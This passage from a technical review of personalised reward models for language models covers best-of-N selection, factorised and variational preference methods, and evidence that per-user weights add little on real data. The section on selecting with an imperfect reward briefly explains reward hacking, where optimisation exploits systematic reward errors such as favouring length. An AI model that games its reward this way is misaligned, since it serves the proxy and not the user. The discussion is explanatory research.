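With eight candidates from that trained model, a type 2 user has only a 13% chance of getting B, even if the system knows their preferences perfectly. The average utility over both types is about 0.65, less than everyone would get from the compromise. If the model gave A and B equally often, eight candidates would include B more than 99% of the time.

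Making the candidates more varied usually takes less computation than generating more of them. In the study of values by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, roughly 4% of single answers leaned traditional, but 60% of the sets of four written in one pass included a traditional answer. If sets were independent and prompts equally difficult, three such sets, or 12 answers, would have a 94% chance of including a traditional answer, while it would take 57 separately sampled answers to reach the same chance. When a developer already knows which styles matter, one candidate in each style is enough.

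### Selecting on an imperfect reward

A larger candidate set also gives errors in $r_u$ more influence. If each learned score is the user's true utility plus an error, the highest-scoring candidate is likely to have a large positive error. When the user likes all the candidates equally, any increase in the top score from adding candidates is entirely error. If the errors are also independent draws from a bell curve, the top score is too high by an average of 1.0 standard deviation with four candidates, 1.8 with 16, and 2.3 with 64.

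If true utilities also follow a bell curve and vary as much as the errors do, half of the selected answer's apparent lead is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) discuss this as the regressional Goodhart effect in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. This kind of random error makes selection less effective, but the selected answer still improves on average as $N$ grows.

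Systematic errors in the reward can make the selected answer worse. If the reward overrates length for someone who likes short answers, a larger set of candidates contains longer answers, and the system will tend to return them. This is usually called reward hacking, and the KL penalty is meant to limit it during training. Per-user rewards are especially at risk because each is estimated from few comparisons, and people with unusual tastes resemble fewer of the users in the training data.

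*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N, with any number of candidates and any model writing them. When reward models are imperfect, their accuracy is a poor guide to the results of using them. In a synthetic setting, Wen and colleagues found that language models optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models capture personal preferences. The rank correlation between its ranking of reward models and their ranking by best-of-N results was only 0.26, and for two other benchmarks it was 0.09.

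Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to earlier evidence cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by win rate. Developers can also keep $N$ small, or give the compromise answer when the top scores are too close to distinguish the candidates.

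### Measured results

Barreto and colleagues tested per-user best-of-N on 500 simulated users whose preferences they knew exactly. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length. Two Gemma 2 models each generated 20 answers to every test prompt. They adapted a reward model to each user from 30 comparisons, then checked whether the user would prefer its pick or that of a pooled reward model. The personalised pick won more often, and its win rate grew as the number of candidates rose to 40.

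Some of that growth is automatic. With only one candidate, both rewards select the same answer, so every comparison is a draw, and adding candidates gives them more chances to differ. The simulated users also disagreed more neatly than real people do, and the experiment included no compromise answer that everyone would find acceptable.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, used nine datasets of texts by real people: short texts such as headlines and tweets, long answers to personal questions, and explanations of product recommendations. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received some information about the user and wrote 64 candidates. The researchers scored each candidate with ROUGE-L, which measures the length of the longest sequence of words that the candidate shares with a text the user had written.

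An oracle that always picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L kept improving up to 64 candidates on all three kinds of task. General reward models were also given the user's profile, but their results stayed flat or fell as candidates were added, except for a slow rise on recommendations. At 64 candidates, the best reward model achieved at most 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single sample, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that each extra candidate is another chance to pick an answer that looks good in general but doesn't suit the user.

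A small ranking model, trained to score candidates from the language model's internal states and the user's profile, improved steadily with more candidates and beat the general reward models on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did better, but scoring a set of candidates with a model that large takes about as much computation as writing them. A 30-million-parameter ranker achieved 45% to 94% of the larger model's gain, depending on the dataset, and scored candidates thousands of times faster.

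The ranker also steered the model as it wrote, by influencing its choice of word whenever the model was uncertain. One steered answer was about as good as the best of two to four candidates on short texts and long answers. On recommendations, it was about as good as a single candidate or the best of two. Steering is useful when generating many candidates would be too slow, but it gives up most of the benefit of selection.

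Ma and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the model can already write personalised answers and that the difficulty lies in picking them out. The oracle compares candidates with the text the user actually wrote, so some of its improvement comes from chance matches in wording that no knowledge of the user could predict. BLEU, a second overlap measure, ranked the same candidate best as ROUGE-L in only 12% to 37% of sets. The ranker also beat the general reward models on BLEU, which it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the quirks of one measure. But an answer can resemble a user's writing without being what the user wants to read, and Ma and colleagues leave a human study for future work.

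Lee and colleagues came closer to testing what people want to read. For PRISM users whose data was not used in training, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each query, each in a different style. Each personalised reward picked one answer, and GPT-5.1 compared it with a pooled reward's pick, using the user's profile, which included their demographics, values and stated preferences for language models. Lee and colleagues' method had the highest win rate of the personalised methods, even for users with only three to five recorded comparisons.

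The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the researchers report win rates relative to the lowest one in the experiment. The eight styles also came from categories that their own reward model had learned, which may have favoured it over the other methods. On a separate test with the participants' actual choices, that model's accuracy for new users was 61.6%, against 60.2% for the pooled reward. GPT-5.1 rated the personalised answers as a better fit to the profiles, but the participants never saw those answers.

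## How a system learns what a particular user prefers

In the running example, a system could identify a user's type from one choice between A and B, because there are only two types and nobody makes a mistake. Real users differ in many ways at once, choose inconsistently and give little feedback. PRISM's participants, for instance, had an average of 5.7 conversations each, according to Lee and colleagues. A system that adapts to individuals must therefore ask users what they want or supplement their feedback with what it has learned from other people.

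### Asking the user

Users can state their preferences in a settings menu or in a written instruction that the system adds to every prompt. This works from the first message, without any history. However, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that people often find their preferences hard to put into words. An instruction can also apply too widely. Someone who writes "keep it short" with emails in mind may get a two-line explanation of a medical diagnosis.

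*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) compared written instructions with preferences learned from choices. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt for the assistant they wanted. Answers generated with these prompts beat non-personalised answers 61.9% of the time. The paper's method, which learns from choices, won 76.7% of the time after five choices per user and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants supplied most of the preference data, and a language model also judged the answers, so the results show which method better satisfied simulated versions of these people.

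A system can also ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you want a quick tip or a full plan?" In the running example, if $p$ is the probability that the user is type 1, the best answer without asking is worth $\max(p,\,1-p,\,0.7)$, while a truthful reply raises the value to 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3 when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. If the effort of replying subtracts 0.15, the system should ask in the first case and not in the second. Each new question requires this effort again, but the system can ask fewer questions if it can apply earlier replies to new prompts.

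### Shared features and personal weights

The most common way to generalise from a user's choices is to factorise the reward:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Each feature $\phi_k$ scores an answer on one quality, such as brevity or warmth, and the scores are the same for everyone. The weight $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that quality. A neural network can learn the features from many users' comparisons, so developers don't have to choose them by hand. Training fits the features and those users' weights together, making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

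A system can learn a user's preferences from a few comparisons if it has only a few numbers to estimate. Bose and colleagues start from a reward model that represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward for each user would have 4,096 weights. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information. Ten choices can't determine thousands of weights, but they may give a fair estimate of the weights on six or eight features. However, the system can learn only preferences that those features express. If none of them responds to bullet points, for example, the system can't learn that a user hates bullet points, however many comparisons it sees.

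Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and the system starts a new user at $w=(0,0)$, which predicts that every choice is a coin toss. The user picks a short answer over a longer, equally warm one. The chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's are $d_1=(2,0)$. The user then picks an answer that is warmer but somewhat longer than its rival, with $d_2=(-1,2)$. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a step size of 1, gives

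$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\sum_i\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)\big)\,d_i=\tfrac12(2,0)+\tfrac12(-1,2)=(0.5,\,1).$$

Each choice moves the weights towards whatever the chosen answer had more of. The factor $1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, so less probable choices move the weights more. The updated model gives the user's two choices probabilities of 73% and 82%. If one answer in a new pair is a point briefer and the other is a point warmer, the model predicts a 62% chance that the user will choose the warmer one.

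Further steps would keep increasing both weights, because larger weights always fit these two choices better. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large weights. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This rules out a negative weight on brevity, so the model needs a separate feature that favours detail to represent people who want long answers.

### Four versions of the idea

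| Method | What all users share | What the system fits for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Base rewards computed from an existing reward model | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 |
| PReF | Base rewards learned from many users' choices on the same pairs | Weights of either sign, from questions selected for that user |
| Reward features | Features learned by retraining a whole reward model | Weights of either sign |
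| PAL | Prototype users in a learned space | A mixture of the prototypes |

LoRe, PReF (the method of Shenfeld and colleagues) and the reward features of Barreto and colleagues are nearly the same model, which three groups proposed at about the same time. *PAL* (2024) instead places answers and users in one space and scores an answer by its distance from the user's ideal point, so it can easily represent a preference for medium-length answers. A single weight on brevity always ranks the compromise C between A and B, whereas an ideal point at medium length ranks C first. The two approaches differ less in practice, because a learned feature can also peak at medium length. Bose and colleagues show that a variant of PAL in which the ideal point varies with the prompt is a special case of the factorised reward.

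The shared features have to be learned from data that distinguish between users. Barreto and colleagues took a pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to ten choices by each simulated user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that pooled training had not produced the features on which users differed.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a reward model can do on the whole population than on its training data. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows. With a fixed number of raters, it levels off above zero no matter how many comparisons each rater makes, because the raters may not be typical. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. But with one comparison per person, the data are no more informative than anonymous data, so developers need several comparisons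 from each of many people.

PReF is more demanding because it needs many people to judge the same pairs. Its training starts with a table of choices that has a row for each user and a column for each pair. A standard matrix method finds the few patterns that explain most of the choices, and training then refines the features and weights together. Without the matrix step, results varied much more between training runs. Few public datasets have enough overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add judgements to PRISM until each prompt had 50.

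PReF also selects each question by looking for the pair of answers whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. If the first four questions all compared short answers with long ones, the weight on warmth would still be almost unknown, so the next pair should differ in warmth. On the augmented PRISM data, 15 questions selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

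### What the factorised methods achieved

Bose and colleagues report how often LoRe and a pooled reward correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | New users | Choices used per new user | Pooled reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
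| PRISM | 643 real participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users favour LoRe because each one's preferences are a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, the form LoRe assumes. For the summaries, the table shows results after training on 150 comparisons from each of 20 other annotators. With 100 comparisons each, the pooled reward got 60.0% and LoRe 66.2%, so the extra 50 per annotator removed more than half of LoRe's lead. The PRISM result is surprising because the largest gain on real people came from the fewest choices. Lee and colleagues reran LoRe on PRISM with a different underlying model and got 59.7% for new users, slightly below their pooled reward, so the 71% needs independent confirmation.

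Barreto and colleagues also obtained their main results with simulated users. In a somewhat more realistic test, they used existing reward models as the users, since each reflects the pooled judgements of some group of people. They adapted their model to each held-out reward model using 50 comparisons. In most cases, the adapted model matched or beat both a pooled reward and the refitted last layer. However, they had first removed pairs on which at most two of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test gives little evidence about typical prompts.

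PReF's best evidence comes from 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned their preferences from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, volunteers compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version adapted to those preferences, and chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The system had learned its features entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they transferred to real ones. But the volunteers never saw answers adapted to somebody else's preferences, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

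### Encoding a user's comparisons

Variational preference learning, or VPL, which *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced, replaces the fitting of weights with a second neural network. This encoder takes the user's past comparisons $D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, which serves as a code for the user. The reward model then scores answers with $r(x,y,z)$. Training for each user maximises

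$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(\text{the user's choices}\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve. The first term favours codes that predict the user's choices. The second discourages codes that stray far from the typical range. Because training draws $z$ at random, the reward model also learns to handle codes that lie between those of the training users.

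The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, and adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder. The common failure is posterior collapse. If a user's few comparisons hardly improve the predictions, the encoder can avoid the penalty by assigning every user almost the same distribution, and the reward model behaves like one pooled across users. Lee and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of VPL when feedback is sparse.

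Tests by other groups fit this description. With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL's win rate over the original model rose from 78% after five choices to 80% after ten, and was still 80% after 20. PReF's rose from 77% to 83% and then 85% at the same points. Bose and colleagues report that VPL's codes barely changed as they supplied more comparisons, and that on PRISM it predicted new users' choices with 58.2% accuracy, against 61.0% for a pooled reward. Both groups were promoting other methods, so they had less reason to make VPL perform as well as it could.

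Variational reward factorisation, the method of Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with shared base rewards. The encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve with centre $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$, then merges a user's curves:

$$m_u=\frac{\sum_i m_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},\qquad s_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}.$$

Clear comparisons count for more than ambiguous ones, and the estimate of a user's preferences narrows as comparisons accumulate. The system also learns a reference curve for each base reward. The closer a user's curve is to a reference curve, in both centre and spread, the more weight the system gives that base reward for that user. Someone with three comparisons can therefore benefit from patterns the system found in other users.

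Uncertainty also makes the predictions more cautious. Suppose a user's weight is divided equally between two base rewards. One scores the first answer three points higher than the second, and the other scores it one point lower. On average, the first answer leads by one point, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers it. The variance between the two base rewards is 4, so the method divides the lead by $\sqrt{1+4\pi/8}$, or about 1.6, and predicts 65%. This adjustment seems important, since accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 58.1% when Lee and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

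A weakness of the merging formula is that the combined variance depends on how clear each comparison is, not on whether the comparisons agree. A user who makes contradictory choices can therefore get a confident estimate in the middle. For example, two comparisons centred at $-1$ and $+1$, each with a variance of 0.5, produce an estimate of 0 with a variance of 0.25. Two equally clear comparisons both centred at $+1$ produce the same variance. The cautious predictions may compensate if a user in the middle gets weight on several base rewards that disagree.

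### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A language model can also adapt to a user's comparisons given in its prompt, without fitting any parameters for that user. Adding the examples may not be enough on its own, since the models Barreto and colleagues tested this way did no better than chance. *FSPO* (2025), short for few-shot preference optimisation, trains the model for this task. In training, the model gets some of a user's labelled pairs and learns to favour the answers that the same user would choose on other prompts. After training on synthetic preferences, it can adapt to a new person from a few pairs. In a role-play test with 1,500 users, scored automatically, FSPO had a win rate of 82.6%, compared with 63.2% for a model that received the same examples without the special training.

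Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask whether this kind of adaptation can work for people unlike anyone in the training data. They prove that a simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can go on making wrong predictions about such a user even with unlimited comparisons. Their remedy is to record how long the user takes to decide. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of decision times that the paper uses,

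$$r_u(x,y)-r_u(x,y')=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]},$$

where $z$ is $+1$ if the user picks $y$ and $-1$ if they pick $y'$, and $t$ is the decision time. If the gap in reward doubles from three points to six, the chance of picking the better answer rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by 45%.

The paper proves its negative result only for a single-layer network that decodes choices linearly, though it describes the result as a fundamental limit of binary choices. Logistic regression would find the correct weights from choices alone, given the same features and unlimited suitable comparisons. Decision times could still reduce the number of comparisons needed. But using them for an individual is harder than in the theory, because the proof averages the times of many people with identical preferences.

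In the human test, 42 people chose between foods, not chatbot answers. For people unlike those in the training data, including decision times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples. In a chat, decision time would also depend on the length of the answers, the user's reading speed and interruptions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that decision times may be hard to measure reliably.

Another approach condenses a user's history into a written profile. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this for reward models, giving them a persona to guide their judgements. A profile such as "likes short answers with an example first" takes up less of the prompt than ten pairs of answers, and users can read and correct it. However, the profile may omit details that matter later or turn a few choices into a stereotype. The reward model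 also has to use the profile well. *Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and current models perform poorly on it.

### When the same person wants different things

Most of these methods give each user one set of weights or one code, but a person may want brevity at work and detail when studying. Suppose a user favours the short answer in ten choices at work and the detailed answer in ten choices while studying, always by the same margin. The best single weight on brevity is then zero, so the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both settings, even though the user was consistent in each.

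Because the features depend on the prompt, a single set of weights can capture some preferences that change with context. For example, if nearly everyone wants more detail when studying, a feature can measure whether an answer has the right length for its task, and one weight on that feature works for both studying and other tasks. A system needs separate weights $w_{u,c}$ for user $u$ in context $c$ only where the user departs from the usual pattern.

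Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the mixture of rewards depend on context. They train several reward models on ordinary comparisons, along with a router, a small network that decides how much each reward model counts for a given prompt. The predicted preference is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the router's weight on reward model $k$. The training data need not identify users or say which quality each choice reflects.

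The router then learns from a few examples that include a stated context, such as an instruction to judge answers on scientific rigour. After each example, the method multiplies every reward model's weight by $\exp(-\text{loss}/\tau)$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a brevity model and a detail model start with equal weights, and someone in a study context picks the detailed answer. If the brevity model gave that choice a probability of 20% and the detail model 80%, those percentages become their new weights when $\tau=1$. The router learns to produce these weights from the prompt and context, so it can set weights for new contexts without further labels. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 examples for each quality.

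The next table compares the complete method with a single reward model and with a mixture whose router never learned from contexts. The RPR and HelpSteer2 datasets compare answers on several qualities, such as humour or correctness.

| Test set | Single reward | Mixture without context | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |

On RPR, most of the gain came from having several reward models, and learning from contexts added less than four points. When Shen and colleagues trained on a much larger general dataset and tested on RPR, the single reward model scored 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. The contexts were partly synthetic and always explicit. For HelpSteer2, the researchers wrote the relevant quality into the prompt. This tests whether the system can follow a stated criterion, but most users don't state theirs. Shen and colleagues leave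 implicit signals, such as earlier turns in a conversation, to future work.

MiCRo's router responds to context but not to a particular person's history, whereas LoRe and PReF do the opposite. A system could combine the two approaches by starting with the user's overall weights in each context and adjusting them based on the user's choices there. It should adjust them slowly, because 20 comparisons split evenly across five contexts leave only four for each. To tell a stable trait from a passing need, developers can fit weights to a user's choices on one kind of task and test whether they predict choices on another. If a preference for brevity learned from emails also predicts the user's choices on study questions, it is probably a stable trait.

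### New users and changing tastes

When a user has made no choices, the system has no data to fit. PReF's penalty then sets every weight to zero, which scores all answers equally. A better starting point is the average of existing users' weights, because applying it to the shared features gives those users' average reward. The new user's choices can then move the weights away from the average. PReF would get these choices by asking the user for about 15 comparisons, which is a lot for someone who only wants help with an email.

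Feedback from ordinary use is less of a burden on users, but it covers only the answers the system shows. Once the system has inferred that a user likes short answers, it may stop offering detailed ones, and the user can no longer show that the inference was wrong. Occasionally offering two different answers would reveal such mistakes. Bose and colleagues suggest this kind of exploration for future work.

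Preferences also change. Sun and colleagues note that people's judgements shift as they gain experience. A beginner who needs every programming step explained may want only the code six months later. If 50 old choices favoured detail and ten recent ones favour brevity, counting them equally gives a five-to-one majority for detail. Giving each old choice a tenth of the weight of a recent one gives a two-to-one majority for brevity. But this discounting also weakens good evidence about tastes that haven't changed. PReF and variational reward factorisation both treat a user's preferences as fixed, so their estimates become more certain with each choice even if those preferences have changed. Lee and colleagues list adaptation to changing preferences as future work.

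### Storage and privacy

Factorised rewards need little storage. Eight weights at four bytes each take 32 bytes, or 32 megabytes for a million users. A separate reward model of 600 million parameters for each of those users would take over a million gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Computing the weights is more demanding. In measurements by Lee and colleagues, methods that fit weights took 83 to 114 milliseconds per user, while their encoder took 0.6, not counting the time the language model needed to process the comparisons. For a million users, fitting would take about a day or more, compared with ten minutes for the encoder.

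Methods that put comparisons in the prompt need little computation in advance but add some to every request. If each of ten comparisons includes two 300-word answers, the model has to process roughly 8,000 extra tokens each time, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. A written profile reduces this to a few dozen tokens.

Any of these records can reveal something private. A weight on brevity is fairly harmless, but a weight on religious content may disclose a user's faith, and a written profile may state it outright. A profile at least lets users see and correct what the system has recorded. Factorised weights can allow this too if the features have clear meanings. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each of PReF's base rewards, and it gave the rewards labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". VPL's codes have no such labels.

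Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can train the shared features centrally and learn each user's weights locally. A person's choices could then stay on their own device, with only a few numbers sent to the server. But the weights are meaningful only with the features they were fitted to. When the developer retrains the features, the system has to fit the weights again, from either the original choices or new ones. A developer who deletes the original choices to protect privacy may therefore have to ask users for new ones after an update.

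## Whether individual preferences can be predicted from real data

Every method for learning a user's preferences assumes that people who choose different answers have different, stable tastes. But they may be choosing carelessly or responding to circumstances the system can't see. In that case, a system could record a hundred of someone's choices and still predict the next one no better than a reward model trained on everyone's choices. Testing how far the assumption holds requires data on real people's choices.

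### How PRISM collected its comparisons

Many tests of personalised rewards use PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their experience with language models and how they wanted a model to behave. They then held live conversations with anonymous models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. Researchers turn the scores into comparisons by pairing the preferred answer with the others.

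The data are well suited to studying individual taste because participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and a pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the person's profile. But participants wrote their own prompts, so few people judged the same pair of answers, which makes it hard to tell an unusual taste from an unusual prompt.

Many of the comparisons also have little to do with taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the South African president was. The participant preferred the model that named Cyril Ramaphosa to one that named Jacob Zuma, who had left office. Nearly everyone would make that choice, so a system can learn nothing from it about this participant in particular.

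### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much the personal part of a reward adds on real data. They start from the factorised reward, in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and split the weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y)=(\bar w+\delta_u)\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

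The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between user $u$'s weights and $\bar w$. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, $\bar w$ is $(0.5,\,1)$, and one user's $\delta_u$ is $(-1,\,0)$. This user's total weights are $(-0.5,\,1)$, so the model predicts that they like warmth as much as everyone else but prefer longer answers. If $\delta_u$ were zero, the model would predict that they prefer shorter ones.

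Each feature is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that Skywork, an existing reward model, uses to represent an answer. Training leaves Skywork unchanged and fits the features, the shared weights and the personal weights $\delta_u$ together, with a separate penalty on the size of each set of weights. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves a single reward function for everyone, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal weights contributed.

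The researchers used data from 200 annotators in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset with deliberately varied candidate answers, and 1,029 participants in PRISM. The Community Alignment annotators each had at least 50 usable pairs in English, with a median of 225, and the PRISM participants had roughly a tenth as much data each. The researchers held out whole conversation turns for testing so that no answer appeared in both the training and the test data.

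### No measurable gain from the personal part

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of the held-out choices, compared with 64% for Skywork. Removing the personal weights changed its accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. (Elsewhere Eldagla and colleagues give the same figure as the contribution of the personal weights, which would reverse the sign, but either way the effect is indistinguishable from zero.) The three-point improvement over Skywork therefore came entirely from a better estimate of the preferences that annotators shared. On both datasets, the reward fitted to a person predicted their choices no better than the reward fitted to another person chosen at random.

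The margin of 0.0019 is the spread between training runs with different random starting points and numbers of features. It doesn't include how much the result might change with a different group of 200 annotators.

A heavy penalty on the personal weights could also have produced a null result, and the tuning procedure chose the heaviest penalty in its initial grid. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with nine penalty settings, including no penalty. With no penalty, the change was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, though 37 people are too few to rule out a small gain.

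In another test, they fitted the features and shared weights to 140 annotators and then learned only the personal weights for the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

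Personalisation never helped, and with five or ten pairs the personal weights seem to have fitted mostly noise. The shared weights worked as well for these new users as for the annotators they were learned from, and beat Skywork by 2.9 points.

### Can the method find preferences that are there?

A null result means little if the method can't detect real differences between users, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes. These users all judged answers from the same pool and supplied an average of 240 pairs each, about as many as the median annotator in Community Alignment. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of their choices, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a simulated user's own reward was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, compared with roughly zero for real people.

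The second control used the real answers from PRISM and only 15 pairs per user. The researchers picked a direction in Skywork's representation, removed any preference the data already showed along it, and inserted an artificial one. Half the users then favoured answers further along that direction, and the rest favoured answers further in the opposite direction. Accuracy was 0.54 without the artificial preference and 0.83 with it, so PRISM's small number of comparisons per person is enough to reveal some kinds of individual preference.

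However, the planted preferences were easy to find. In the PRISM test, the weakest one was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' representations. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the part along a random direction would be only 1/64 of the full size, and the weakest planted preference was about 32 times that. There were also only two camps, so each user's choices helped to identify the tastes of half the population. The 60 simulated users had more varied tastes, but they never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs to which a user was nearly indifferent. These controls make it unlikely that the method missed strong, simple differences between people, but it could have missed subtler ones.

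### The error behind LoRe's figures

The null result conflicts with the largest published gain on real users. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of new PRISM participants' choices, ten percentage points more than a pooled reward. Eldagla and colleagues trace LoRe's high accuracy to a mistake in its released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the reward model received the rejected answers with added brackets, quotation marks and commas. The model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone, in both training and test data. Formatting both answers the same way reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

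They also fixed a mistake in the code, which was supposed to keep the learned rewards close to the original reward model's scoring layer but had loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe did about three points worse than Skywork. LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of them but only 61% of the held-out ones.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the preprocessing bug had affected its published numbers. They cite no public reply or correction, so this account comes from one side, but it fits the poor result that Lee and colleagues got when they reran LoRe on PRISM. The faulty code gave 98%, not the published 71%, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues did not recheck LoRe's results on Reddit summaries or simulated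 users. For PRISM, at least, the 71% is no longer good evidence that LoRe can predict individual preferences.

### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues say they have not shown that individual preferences are absent. Their method can find only preferences that are a weighted sum of the numbers Skywork learned from pooled data. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model also failed for Barreto and colleagues, and nobody has yet shown that retraining the whole model would make prediction succeed on PRISM or Community Alignment.

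Each annotator may also have made fewer decisions than the number of comparisons implies. One choice among four answers can produce three comparisons, one for each rejected answer. At that rate, the median annotator's 225 comparisons would come from only about 75 decisions, many of them based on the answers' quality rather than the annotator's taste.

The candidate answers may have differed too little in the qualities people disagree about. In PRISM, both answers after the opening turn come from the same model. Community Alignment has more varied candidates, but its designers varied them by values rather than style. In that dataset, always predicting that an annotator would choose the answer with more words was right 50.8% of the time. Annotators may not care about length, those who prefer long answers may balance those who prefer short ones, or the answers may have been similar in length.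 The data are therefore a weak test of whether a system can learn which users want brief advice and which want a detailed plan.

The method could also miss preferences that change with the situation, because it gives each person a single set of weights.

### Positive evidence, and how much of it is human

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compares eight ways of predicting preferences on three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, has simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. The second, Personal-LLM, uses eight existing reward models in place of users. The third contains five human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

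| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human | 49% | 81–87% |

Personalisation worked well on the synthetic data, where methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. It especially helped with one Personal-LLM user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model failed to predict this user's preferences, but a separate model trained on the user's own choices succeeded. On the human data, however, personalised methods did about as well as the pooled model, except one that put past choices in the prompt, which did worse.

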